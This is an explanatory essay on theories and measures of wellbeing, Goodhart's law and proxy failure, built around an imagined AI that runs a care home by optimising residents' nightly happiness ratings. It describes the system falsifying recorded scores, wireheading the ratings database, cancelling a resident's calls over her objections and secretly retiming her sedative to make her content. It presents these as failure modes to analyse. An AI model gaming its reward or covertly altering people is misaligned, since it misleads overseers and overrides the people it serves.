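# Optimising measures of wellbeing: how proxies for happiness fail and why their meaning needs human judgement

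## Wellbeing, its measures, and what happens when a measure becomes a goal

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Nobody can observe it directly, so a government that wants its citizens to live well, a company that wants contented users and an engineer building an AI system to help people all rely on proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, such as income, length of life, the answer to a survey question or minutes spent watching videos. Proxies can describe fairly well how people are doing, but they are risky as goals, because there are usually ways to raise the number that do nothing for the people concerned, and some that harm them.

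People disagree about the remedy. One view is that governments and designers should measure wellbeing as well as they can, openly aim to improve the result, and replace bad measures with better ones. Another gives priority to what people want or would choose, even when something else would make them happier. A third is that nobody can fix the meaning of happiness in advance, in a formula or in software, and that the people affected have to keep judging what counts. Much of this disagreement comes from an older one about what wellbeing is.

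### Three theories of wellbeing

Ethicists now usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows this division.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so happiness, in the sense of pleasant feeling, is the whole of wellbeing. In the simplest version, from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Critics have two well-known objections. The first is that if only duration and intensity matter, an oyster with some faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human being who dies at eighty, which many people refuse to believe. The second comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that would give its user any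 experience, such as writing a great novel, with no awareness of being on the machine. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, since we want to do things and not merely to have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that people may be happier for holding the common-sense beliefs behind this reaction, in which case those beliefs are poor evidence about what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the argument as a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine example alone.

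According to a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The user of Nozick's machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, even though he believes he has. The theory owes its present dominance at least as much to economics as to arguments like this. Economists can observe choices, but pleasure cannot be observed directly and is hard to compare between people, so they came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of the preferences that choices reveal.

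A desire theory of wellbeing needs a rule for which desires count. If all of them do, satisfying an addict's cravings counts as a benefit. Derek Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and endless supply satisfies. The addict satisfies many desires but seems no better off. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this problem, but it still counts the desire of a monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and prefers to stay because he has no conception of anything else. Requiring full information addresses the monk's case, but not that of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A more general doubt goes back to Aristotle: we seem to want things because we think them good, rather than making them good by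 wanting them.

Objective list theories of wellbeing include goods beyond pleasure and satisfied desire, commonly knowledge and friendship. Critics usually complain that these lists are elitist because they seem to count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which friendship, for example, benefits a person only if they enjoy or want it. Others add autonomy to the list, by which they mean living one's own life in an informed way.

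None of these theories settles how anyone may treat another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still forbid all paternalistic interference. An official or AI designer who had found the right theory would still have to ask whether they may apply it to people against their wishes.

### Three kinds of measure

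An objective indicator is a proxy, such as income, lifespan or hours of sleep, that a record-keeper can collect without asking how the person feels. Indexes such as the United Nations' Human Development Index combine several. These indicators fit best with an objective-list view of wellbeing, which requires someone to decide what goes on the list. The World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how their inhabitants rate their own lives, objects that the variables and weights in such indexes reflect the interests of the teams preparing them. Records can also be less objective than they look. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe an analysis of medical records in which accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies seemed to predict strokes. The data recorded a stroke only when someone had gone to a doctor, been tested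 and received the billing code, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

A self-report is a person's own answer about their wellbeing. The OECD's guidance for national statistical offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), separates life evaluation (a considered judgement on one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that what one does is worthwhile). The main question, as worded in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report instead uses a ladder with the best possible life on the top step. It gives the ladder priority over questions about yesterday's emotions because those answers mostly reflect the events of that day.

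The World Happiness Report and the OECD define wellbeing differently. The World Happiness Report defines it as the quality of life as a person experiences it, and holds that health, wealth and relationships are good because they help people to feel good, a view close to hedonism. The OECD treats feelings and life evaluations as one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and several others. A policy could therefore raise wellbeing under one definition and leave it unchanged under the other.

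Self-reports of wellbeing carry information. According to the OECD, they correlate with people's later health and success at work. But they also vary with survey conditions that have no bearing on people's lives. People give higher scores over the telephone than face to face, and usually lower scores on the web. Asking about income or discrimination just beforehand can change the answer, and answers about feelings also vary with the day of the week. The OECD also rules out having one household member answer for another.

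Smiles, clicks and viewing time are behavioural signs. They cost little to collect, arrive continuously, and don't require asking anyone a question. Online companies rely heavily on them. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in 2012 Google took increased YouTube viewing as a signal that people were happier with what they found there. They may have been, but people also keep watching what they find hard to stop watching, and Thomas and Uminsky add that companies gather this kind of data on sites they have engineered to be addictive.

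### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary targets. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable link with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these links had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In his later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

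The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had this idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark was only about a statistic that stops working, but Campbell also worried about harm to the activity the statistic was meant to track, such as teaching or policing.

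Strathern's sentence is the catchiest of the three but the least exact, because measures used as targets fail by degrees and for different reasons, and some stay useful for quite a while. An imaginary case makes these differences easier to see.

### A care home and its evening ratings

Suppose an AI system runs daily life in a care home with forty residents. It sets mealtimes, activities, visits, lighting and the carers' rounds, and it schedules medicines within limits a doctor has approved. Every evening at seven, each resident uses a tablet to rate how happy their day was, from 0 to 10. The owners score the system by the average rating.

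In machine learning, that average is the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes. The system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, such as playing music at four if the lounge is quiet or serving an early supper after a bad night. Optimisation is the search for the policy with the highest score, often by trying variations and keeping those that raise the ratings. This search can produce odd results. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was a legal move. An extreme case is wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain or on the reward signal. It is named after the idea of a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. Overwriting the tablet's database with tens would be wireheading, as would putting such a wire into the residents' brains.

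The rating measures happiness, which may be only a part of the wellbeing that the owners presumably want. It can therefore mislead them by misstating happiness or by missing any other parts of wellbeing. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation itself breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

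Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Write the measure as M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is random error. Options with a very high M tend to have a high G and also a lucky e, so the winner usually disappoints. If both parts follow a normal distribution, and one counts everything from the average, then

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Say that on a single evening the error varies as much as the activities themselves do. An activity that scores 2 points above the usual on its one trial is then worth about 1 point, because half of the excess was luck. Another that has averaged 1.5 points above the usual over fifty evenings is worth nearly all of it. A system that goes by raw scores picks the wrong one. Forty residents do not help: the OECD considers its questions on yesterday's feelings unsuitable for surveys of fewer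 than 2,000 people, since anybody's yesterday may have been untypical.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest form to counter, by using Bayes' rule to discount surprising scores, as the formula does. The discount corrects the forecast but cannot supply information that the ratings lack, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some gap between an inexact measure and its goal as unavoidable. Still, in this simple model the activity with the good score is probably better than average, so the system wastes some effort but does no harm. This is not true of every proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on how the proxy's largest errors are distributed.

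Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it correlated with the goal. In the home's old records, days with slightly less physiotherapy got better ratings, and rightly so, because the residents had a nicer day and lost nothing by it. Optimising further for ratings leads to a schedule with no physiotherapy, no difficult news from relatives and no effort of any kind. The residents have pleasant evenings, but over the winter they lose the strength to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that sometimes the trouble is a simplified model that fits only the observed range, like a straight line through part of a curve. In other cases the relation itself changes past some boundary; one of their examples is a gauge that under-reads once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. A rating scale that stops at 10 has the same kind of boundary. *Embedded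 Agency* notes that this problem is harder to anticipate than noise, because the change can come sharply as a system grows more powerful.

In causal Goodhart, someone tries to improve an outcome by changing a sign of it instead of a cause. Suppose residents who finish their supper give higher ratings because feeling well improves both their appetite and their view of the day. Having carers press everyone to clear their plates would then make nobody happier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models optimised against a learned score, gives a similar example. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, selecting for the score produces longer answers that are no better.

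The evening rating is itself a sign of how a resident's day went. A good day leaves the resident in a good mood at seven o'clock, and the mood raises the rating. Serving pudding at five to seven also raises the mood and the rating, even if the day was no better, so the rating carries less information about the day. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on an intermediary, and they stress that it requires no mistake about how things work. A designer who understood moods and ratings perfectly would still break the link between the day and the rating by raising the mood directly.

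Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims. A carer whose bonus depends on the average score helps a resident press 9. The manager fills vacancies with cheerful applicants. A resident who has noticed that a 3 brings a worried supervisor to the door presses 8 to be left alone. Campbell's law covers these cases. Goodhart's later account adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may not intervene when they see others manipulating the result. Owners who print the average in their brochure have the same incentive. The adversary might also be the trained policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out that possibility because the models it studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate their proxy, and it cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

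### Ignoring, faking and altering

Ruth, one of the residents, telephones her sister every evening at six. They quarrel, Ruth is often upset afterwards, and at seven she rates the day a 4. She still would not give up the calls.

A system that optimises Ruth's rating could stop her calls to her sister. She protests, but the system ignores her choice, so she watches a film instead and by seven honestly rates the day a 6. The measurement is accurate, since she did feel better that evening, and she is still the same woman who wanted to ring her sister. A hedonist might even think her better off, if later evenings are like this one. On a desire theory she has lost something that her rating does not measure, and anyone who includes close relationships on their objective list would agree.

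The system could instead leave the calls alone and change the score that gets recorded. It could crudely store an 8 when Ruth presses 4, a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. More subtly, it could move her question to half past five, before the call. Either way, her evening is just as bad and the record is wrong. Better measurement can catch this. For example, a visitor who asks Ruth in private, at a different hour, will notice that her answers do not match the record.

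Or the system could change Ruth. Without telling her, it moves a sedative that the doctor approved for bad nights to teatime, and she no longer thinks of the telephone. At seven she gives the day a 9, and she tells the visitor who asks in private the same. The rating is accurate because the sedative has changed how she feels. Thomas and Uminsky recommend watching several metrics, partly because it is harder to game many at once. That is sound advice against a faked report, but here the other metrics improve too, as Ruth sleeps longer and complains less.

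Months of gentle distraction at six o'clock might also stop Ruth wanting the calls, without any drugs. Changing someone's feelings is not always wrong, and few people would object to an antidepressant that she had asked for. The objection to the teatime sedative is that nobody asked her. This makes it a non-consensual alteration, which is a change to a person's feelings, beliefs or preferences without that person's agreement. Asking her afterwards does not solve the problem, because the sedative will already have made her content with the arrangement.

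## The case for making measured wellbeing the goal

If the care home's owners scrapped the evening ratings, they would still run the home by some number, probably its costs or occupied beds. Supporters of making wellbeing the goal start from this point. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) observes that most AI systems already optimise stand-ins such as engagement, productivity and financial return, and expects more capable systems to magnify the flaws in those targets. Governments similarly use national income as a stand-in. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* (Layard and De Neve, 2023) objects that national income counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one, and leaves out everything that people cannot buy. Goodhart's law applies to these measures too, so supporters conclude that we may as well target wellbeing, since it is what matters.

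### Layard's argument for happiness

In *Should governments promote happiness?*, the British economist Richard Layard (2009) argues that happiness is the overarching good and that other goods owe their value to it. He says that freedom is good perhaps because people feel better when they have it, and that self-sacrifice is good because it makes other people happier. But he points out that nobody can give a reason why it matters that people feel good, and nobody seems to need one.

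To this Layard, in *The Greatest Happiness Principle* (2010), adds a premise about fairness: most of us accept that other people count as much as we do. The two premises together give Bentham's principle that the right policy is the one that produces the most happiness. Layard departs from Bentham only in giving extra weight to the miserable. He writes social welfare as the sum, over everyone, of

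hᵢ^α / α,

where hᵢ is the happiness of person i and α is a number no greater than 1. With α = 1 this is Bentham's plain total. With α = ½, lifting someone from 1 to 2 counts about 2.4 times as much as lifting someone else from 8 to 9. As α falls towards minus infinity, only the least happy person matters.

Layard also has a practical argument. A policy may do well on one goal and badly on another, so a government with several goals needs weights to compare them. In *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* (2023), Layard and the economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve argue that only a single overall objective can supply those weights. They favour life satisfaction partly because they consider it democratic, since people who rate their own lives decide for themselves how much each part of life counts, instead of leaving that to the experts who design an index.

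The argument from "why is it good?" proves less than Layard wants, because although it makes a decent case that happiness needs no further justification, other things might not need one either. A woman who wants to know whether her husband is faithful, even if the answer will make her miserable, may have no deeper reason to offer. The argument is also about feelings, whereas the recommended measure is a judgement about one's life. Ruth might rate her evening a 4 and her life an 8, partly because she has not given up on her sister. A system that maximised her life satisfaction might then protect the calls that a system maximising her evening mood would stop.

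Reviewers of Layard's book on happiness accused him of wanting "happiness police", a charge he finds fatuous. He says a government can create conditions in which people are able to be happy without forcing them to be, just as it can have a policy on universities without forcing anyone to attend one. He expects a government that took happiness seriously to regulate cautiously, because people dislike regulation. His own proposals are mostly familiar. He wants far more psychological therapy, since one in six Britons had diagnosable depression or chronic anxiety when he wrote and only a quarter of them were in treatment. He also wants other countries to copy Sweden's ban on advertising aimed at children under twelve. Economists usually take tastes as given, but Layard thinks advertising changes them for the worse by making people want more, and that moral education could improve them.

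### Life satisfaction in pounds

The British finance ministry's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (HM Treasury, 2021) lets officials put a monetary value on changes in wellbeing. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, for one year. The recommended value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person in each year. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, officials set the bottom of the range to match the value they already put on a year of good health, and took the top from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

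HM Treasury's guidance uses the WELLBY to put the harm of sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property. The estimate draws on a study commissioned by the water company Anglian Water, which compared customers whose property had flooded with customers whose property had not. When a survey asked customers about reducing the risk of such a flood, their answers implied a figure of about £101,500. The ministry suggests that the gap may arise because the study looked at people who had been through a flood, while the survey asked people to imagine one. It accepts that the flooded households might also have differed from the others in other ways.

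These sums inform ministers' decisions, in which life satisfaction counts alongside market prices and other evidence. The government has not made life satisfaction the single goal that Layard wants it to be, and the position has changed little since 2021. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current edition of the main manual for judging public spending, defines the social value of a proposal as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. In June 2026, a member of parliament asked the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records her reply that the new manual reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing. She promised the questioner a meeting with a minister but did not promise to revise the guidance.

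### Do the ratings mean anything?

A price per point makes sense only if the points mean something. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody could compare one person's happiness with another's, and many economists still distrust happiness ratings for this reason. Nobody can check a feeling directly, so in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) looked at what people did after reporting how they felt.

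Kaiser and Oswald used annual surveys that had followed the same people for up to 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia, with roughly 700,000 observations in all. People had rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald checked whether, a year later, they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital, which the paper calls "get-me-out-of-here" actions. They then compared predictions of these actions based on the single satisfaction rating with predictions based on economic and social facts, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. Both sets of predictions also allowed for age, survey year and each person's own average, so the results do not merely show that gloomy people make such changes more often.

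The model with the single satisfaction number explained more of the variation than the model with the social facts in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often only slightly more. For house moves in Germany, it explained 9.1 percent against 8.9 percent. The gap was wider for British job changes, at 4.4 against 2.0 percent. The model with the social facts explained clearly more for Australian house moves, at 22.0 against 19.5 percent, and slightly more for hospital stays in two of the three countries. Hospital stays are an unusual kind of exit, though, because a doctor often makes the decision.

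For the WELLBY, the shape of the relationship matters more than which measure predicted best. The chance of leaving fell by a roughly equal amount with each extra point of satisfaction. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that someone who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10 percent chance of quitting it. The Treasury's arithmetic assumes that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone. Kaiser and Oswald's nearly straight lines give some support to the assumption about equal steps. If people used the scale in very uneven steps, a straight line would appear only if the link between feelings and actions were uneven in just the opposite way, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close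 the scales come to equal steps, since they may be useful without being exact.

Layard and De Neve also report that people's ratings of their own wellbeing agree fairly well with their friends' ratings of them and with electrical activity in certain parts of the brain. But they acknowledge that the ratings are noisy. When people in one study rated their life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

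So sceptics are wrong to think the numbers are meaningless, at least in rich countries. Kaiser says in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* that nobody knows yet whether the pattern holds in low- and middle-income countries. His study also used ratings of particular parts of life, while the WELLBY relies on a rating of life as a whole. Most importantly for anyone who wants to optimise such ratings, nobody in these surveys had much reason to push the answers up, so the results cannot show how reliable the ratings would be if they became a target.

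### When people choose badly for themselves

HM Treasury doubts that people reliably choose what makes them happiest. If they did, a government could rely on their choices and would not need wellbeing ratings. The Treasury cites large surveys showing that the things people think will make them happy do not necessarily do so, and adds that the jobs they take and the neighbourhoods they move to may not bring the experience they predicted. Adaptation is one likely reason. The Treasury cites evidence that people get used to promotions, and to extra income once they have covered basic needs, but not to noise or disagreeable working conditions. Somebody who moves to a loud road for a better-paid job may therefore still be bothered by the noise after getting used to the extra money.

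This is why supporters of the view would sometimes set people's choices aside. The Treasury's guidance suggests that where people make large and systematic mistakes of this sort, life-satisfaction data may be a better source of values than what they say they want or what they buy. *Happiness*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, applies the same idea to AI. People put off important work, overeat and drink to escape their troubles, so an AI system that could estimate how actions affect wellbeing might help them live more happily.

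The evidence shows that people make mistakes, but not that an official or a machine would make fewer. A gap between what people choose and what makes them happiest need not be a mistake, because they may have wanted something else. Ruth, for example, forecasts her evenings very well and makes the call knowing that it will upset her. Under the Treasury's guidance, the two kinds of valuation are expected to coincide only if people's preferences align perfectly with maximising their self-reported wellbeing.

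### Contentment with very little

Other critics think happiness ratings rely too much on people's own judgement. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt to deprivation. A woman who has been poor and subordinate all her life may come to want only what she can get, and may truthfully report that she is content. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. A researcher who asks the woman how satisfied she is, or what she wants, would miss her deprivation. Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Objective indicators such as literacy rates suit this approach because they do not improve when people simply get used to deprivation.

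As Layard reads him, Sen worries that adaptation might justify leaving people in poverty. Layard replies that the rich adapt too, so they would soon get used to having less, and that an extra pound brings a rich person only a tenth as much happiness as it brings someone a tenth as rich. He concludes that happiness research makes a strong case for redistribution. Ratings also reflect hardship far more than a simple account of adaptation would suggest. Layard and De Neve report that average life satisfaction in 2017 to 2019 was 7.8 in Finland and 2.6 in Afghanistan.

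This is a good reply about poverty in general, but it does not deal with the woman who really has adapted. If learning to read would make her no happier, Layard's principle gives no reason to teach her for her own sake. Sen and Nussbaum can say what is wrong with her situation, but as with any objective list, somebody has to choose and weigh the items. Sen suggests letting the population vote on the weights. Layard asks how voters would decide, if not by asking which capabilities contribute most to happiness. They could consult their other values, but Layard is right that an official who discounts a woman's own account of her life needs a better reason than the official's opinion of how she ought to live.

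### Flourishing as an objective for AI

In August 2026, Keyun Ruan and Jonathan Teubner of Harvard and John Bremen of the advisory firm WTW proposed combining the two kinds of measure. They argue that flourishing should become "a governing objective function for AI systems", which plays the same role as a reward function. They define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings, and divide it into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. For each dimension, they pair survey answers with records. For relational wellbeing, for example, they list self-rated loneliness beside the frequency and quality of human contact.

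A weighted average combines the dimensions:

F = w₁ × physical + w₂ × emotional + … + w₆ × planetary,

where the weights add up to 1 and express a society's priorities. When adding up across people, one can also give some of them more weight, to take account of inequality. Return on Flourishing, modelled on a financial return, is the change in F divided by the resources that an AI system or policy used up. For the systems themselves, Ruan and colleagues suggest replacing the usual goal, Π, which stands for profit, engagement or output, with

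R = aΠ + bF.

They expect b to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim.

A weighted average lets a gain in one place hide a loss in another. Suppose that all six weights are equal, and that stopping Ruth's calls raises her emotional score by 2 points and lowers her relational score by 1. F goes up by a sixth of a point, and the system has apparently done well. Ruan and colleagues see this problem. They would ordinarily approve or expand an AI project only if

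- its overall return is positive compared with what would have happened without it;
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand;
- no group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other weights, measures and time spans; and
- no feasible alternative design does better.

The people affected should help set the thresholds and weights. In an imaginary example, a company brings AI into 2,000 jobs over a year. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the five conditions the company has to redesign the work.

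For people judging a project, this is a real improvement on a single score, and a threshold for relational wellbeing could well save Ruth's calls. It is less clear how the conditions would restrain a system optimising R, because R does not include them. A system that maximised R all year and met the five conditions only at an annual review would have a year to find changes that the conditions miss. Ruan and colleagues describe Return on Flourishing as a decision aid and deny that it is a ready-made reward function, which is hard to reconcile with their call for a governing objective. They also want indicators that organisations can track in real time, since surveys are slow and expensive, but this brings back the behavioural signs that are easiest to manipulate. If the system gently distracted Ruth until she preferred chatting with the carers, her contact hours and her satisfaction would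 both look good. None of the listed indicators records whether she agreed to the change. Nobody has tried the scheme in practice, and its weights have no empirical basis yet.

### Happier without having agreed

Suppose the system changes Ruth so that she no longer wants to ring her sister, and that she is happier every day for the rest of her life. A hedonist has to count this as good for her. If it still seems wrong, the hedonist can put that down to status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer the existing state of things merely because it exists. Ruth never chose her attachment to her sister, which formed through childhood and decades of habit. If she had always been content without the calls, nobody would suggest giving her a longing for upsetting ones.

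Reversing the change like this, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call a reversal test, is a fair way to look for bias. But secretly making a contented Ruth restless would wrong her too, so the test doesn't show what people are objecting to. Two other versions of the case are more helpful. In one, Ruth asks for help in letting go of her sister. The change is just as big, yet most of the objection disappears. In the other, Ruth is naturally tiring of the calls, and the system secretly keeps her attached to them. This preserves the status quo, but it seems wrong too. Someone who merely favoured the status quo would judge both cases the other way round. The judgements depend on whether Ruth agreed to what the system does, so status-quo bias is a poor explanation of them.

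A determined hedonist can accept this and say that asking for consent is a useful rule because it generally makes people happier. Layard and De Neve defend rights in this way. They answer the objection that their view would allow pushing a man off a bridge to stop a train and save five others by asking how people would feel about their own lives if such acts became acceptable. Residents who knew that the home put sedatives in the tea would presumably dread drinking it. The reply works less well if the home keeps the practice secret or if the sedative also removes the dread.

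The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that Ruth really is happier for life, which somebody would have to check outside a thought experiment. Kaiser and Oswald made ratings more credible by showing that dissatisfied people went on to leave. A sedated resident who gives her day a 9 does not leave, which is consistent with her rating, but she would also stay if she were simply too drowsy to complain.

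Still, the hedonist's reply has some merit. A preference doesn't deserve protection merely because somebody has it now. Parents and schools shape children's wishes without their consent, and few people would want the woman who never learned to read to remain resigned to her situation. But the reply does not justify secretly changing an adult's wishes.

Most supporters of measured wellbeing do not need it to justify altering people in secret. An official who uses WELLBYs to choose between a bypass and a therapy service alters nobody secretly. Layard's policies require only that a democracy may openly influence tastes through its schools and advertising rules. The AI Safety Book describes a more limited use of wellbeing in AI, in which a separate model penalises any action whose estimated effect on wellbeing falls below a set level. Such a system is not rewarded for raising happiness further,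 so it would gain nothing by sedating Ruth. The textbook also suggests counting autonomy as part of wellbeing, in which case imposing an experience on somebody would rarely if ever improve their life.

The defence is needed when a powerful system is free to maximise happiness and nothing else counts. Critics feared this of the happiness-seeking machines that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in the early 2000s. Although Layard's policies are far from this, his premises are close to it. If, as Layard and De Neve hold, rights are only rules for producing happiness and the same principle determines when to break them, then Ruth's right to be asked lasts only until a system can show that she would be happier without it.

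## The case for putting people's own preferences and consent first

Suppose the system could show that Ruth would be happier without the calls to her sister. People who put preferences first would say that this gives the home a good reason to talk to Ruth, but no right to stop the calls. In their view, a gain in happiness does not entitle anyone to override what an adult wants for her own life.

Two beliefs can lead to this view. One is the desire theory of wellbeing, on which stopping the calls harms Ruth even if it cheers her up. The other is that Ruth has the authority to decide, whether or not she decides well. Someone can hold either belief without the other. A desire theorist, for instance, might frustrate one of Ruth's wishes to satisfy several others. Ruth's authority covers only her own life, so her sister remains free not to pick up the phone.

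### Nozick's machine, premise by premise

Most of the philosophical debate concerns wellbeing, and much of it starts from the experience machine, whose users do not know that they are on it. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, rules out the obvious practical reasons for refusing to plug in. Users float in a tank and choose their experiences from a large library, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. The argument then runs as follows:

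1. If only the way experiences feel from the inside matters to how well a life goes, a life of wonderful experiences on the machine is better than an ordinary real one.
2. Most people would not plug in for life.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters.
4. So how a life feels is not all that makes it go well.

Premise 1 applies hedonism to the case, and surveys can check premise 2. Premise 3 is the weak point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* observes that a preference for reality does not prove that reality is valuable, just as the popularity of wealth does not make it wrong to be indifferent to money. People might also prefer reality out of habit, fear of the technology or worry about their families.

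Nozick's own explanation is that we want to do things, to be a certain sort of person and to be in touch with a reality that people did not make. To test this, he imagines a transformation machine, which would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that they would have produced. He finds these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. In 1989 he added the case of someone who is proud of their art, marriage and children, and never finds out that the critics are only pretending to admire the art, the spouse is having affairs and the children detest them. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, however happy it felt.

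Nozick only partly supports putting preferences first, though. He says that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", so a person who carefully chose to spend her life in the machine would still be missing something. A desire theorist has to say that she may be better off inside. Anyone who gives her authority over her own life has to let her go in, even if they agree with Nozick about what she will miss.

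### Surveys about the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. This supports premise 2 less strongly than it seems to, because about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story excludes, such as that the machine might break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which similar failures of imagination affected 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople who did.

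In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a reversed version of Nozick's thought experiment. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your entire life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should now want to leave. Their answers depended on what they were told about real life. When it meant a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent stayed. In a version that said only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59 percent stayed.

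De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still gives this status-quo bias as an explanation, together with a dislike of risk. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each version went to only 24 students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13 percent when De Brigard reversed the choice, but that figure comes from the prison version alone, and people could prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without any status-quo bias.

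The reversed story also has a status quo, the machine. Weijers therefore wrote a version about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Of 82 students, 54.5 percent said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16 percent who would plug themselves into Nozick's. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of this gap of about 40 percentage points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to balancing the status quo. So status-quo bias seems to be real, but it explains less than a third of the gap.

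Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine, and people can think that reality matters but that so much extra pleasure matters more. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose the real one for Boris. Critics object that participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A better criticism is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, so even someone almost sure that only pleasure matters would sensibly choose it in case reality matters too. Rowland's result suggests that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but it leaves open how much happiness they would give up for it.

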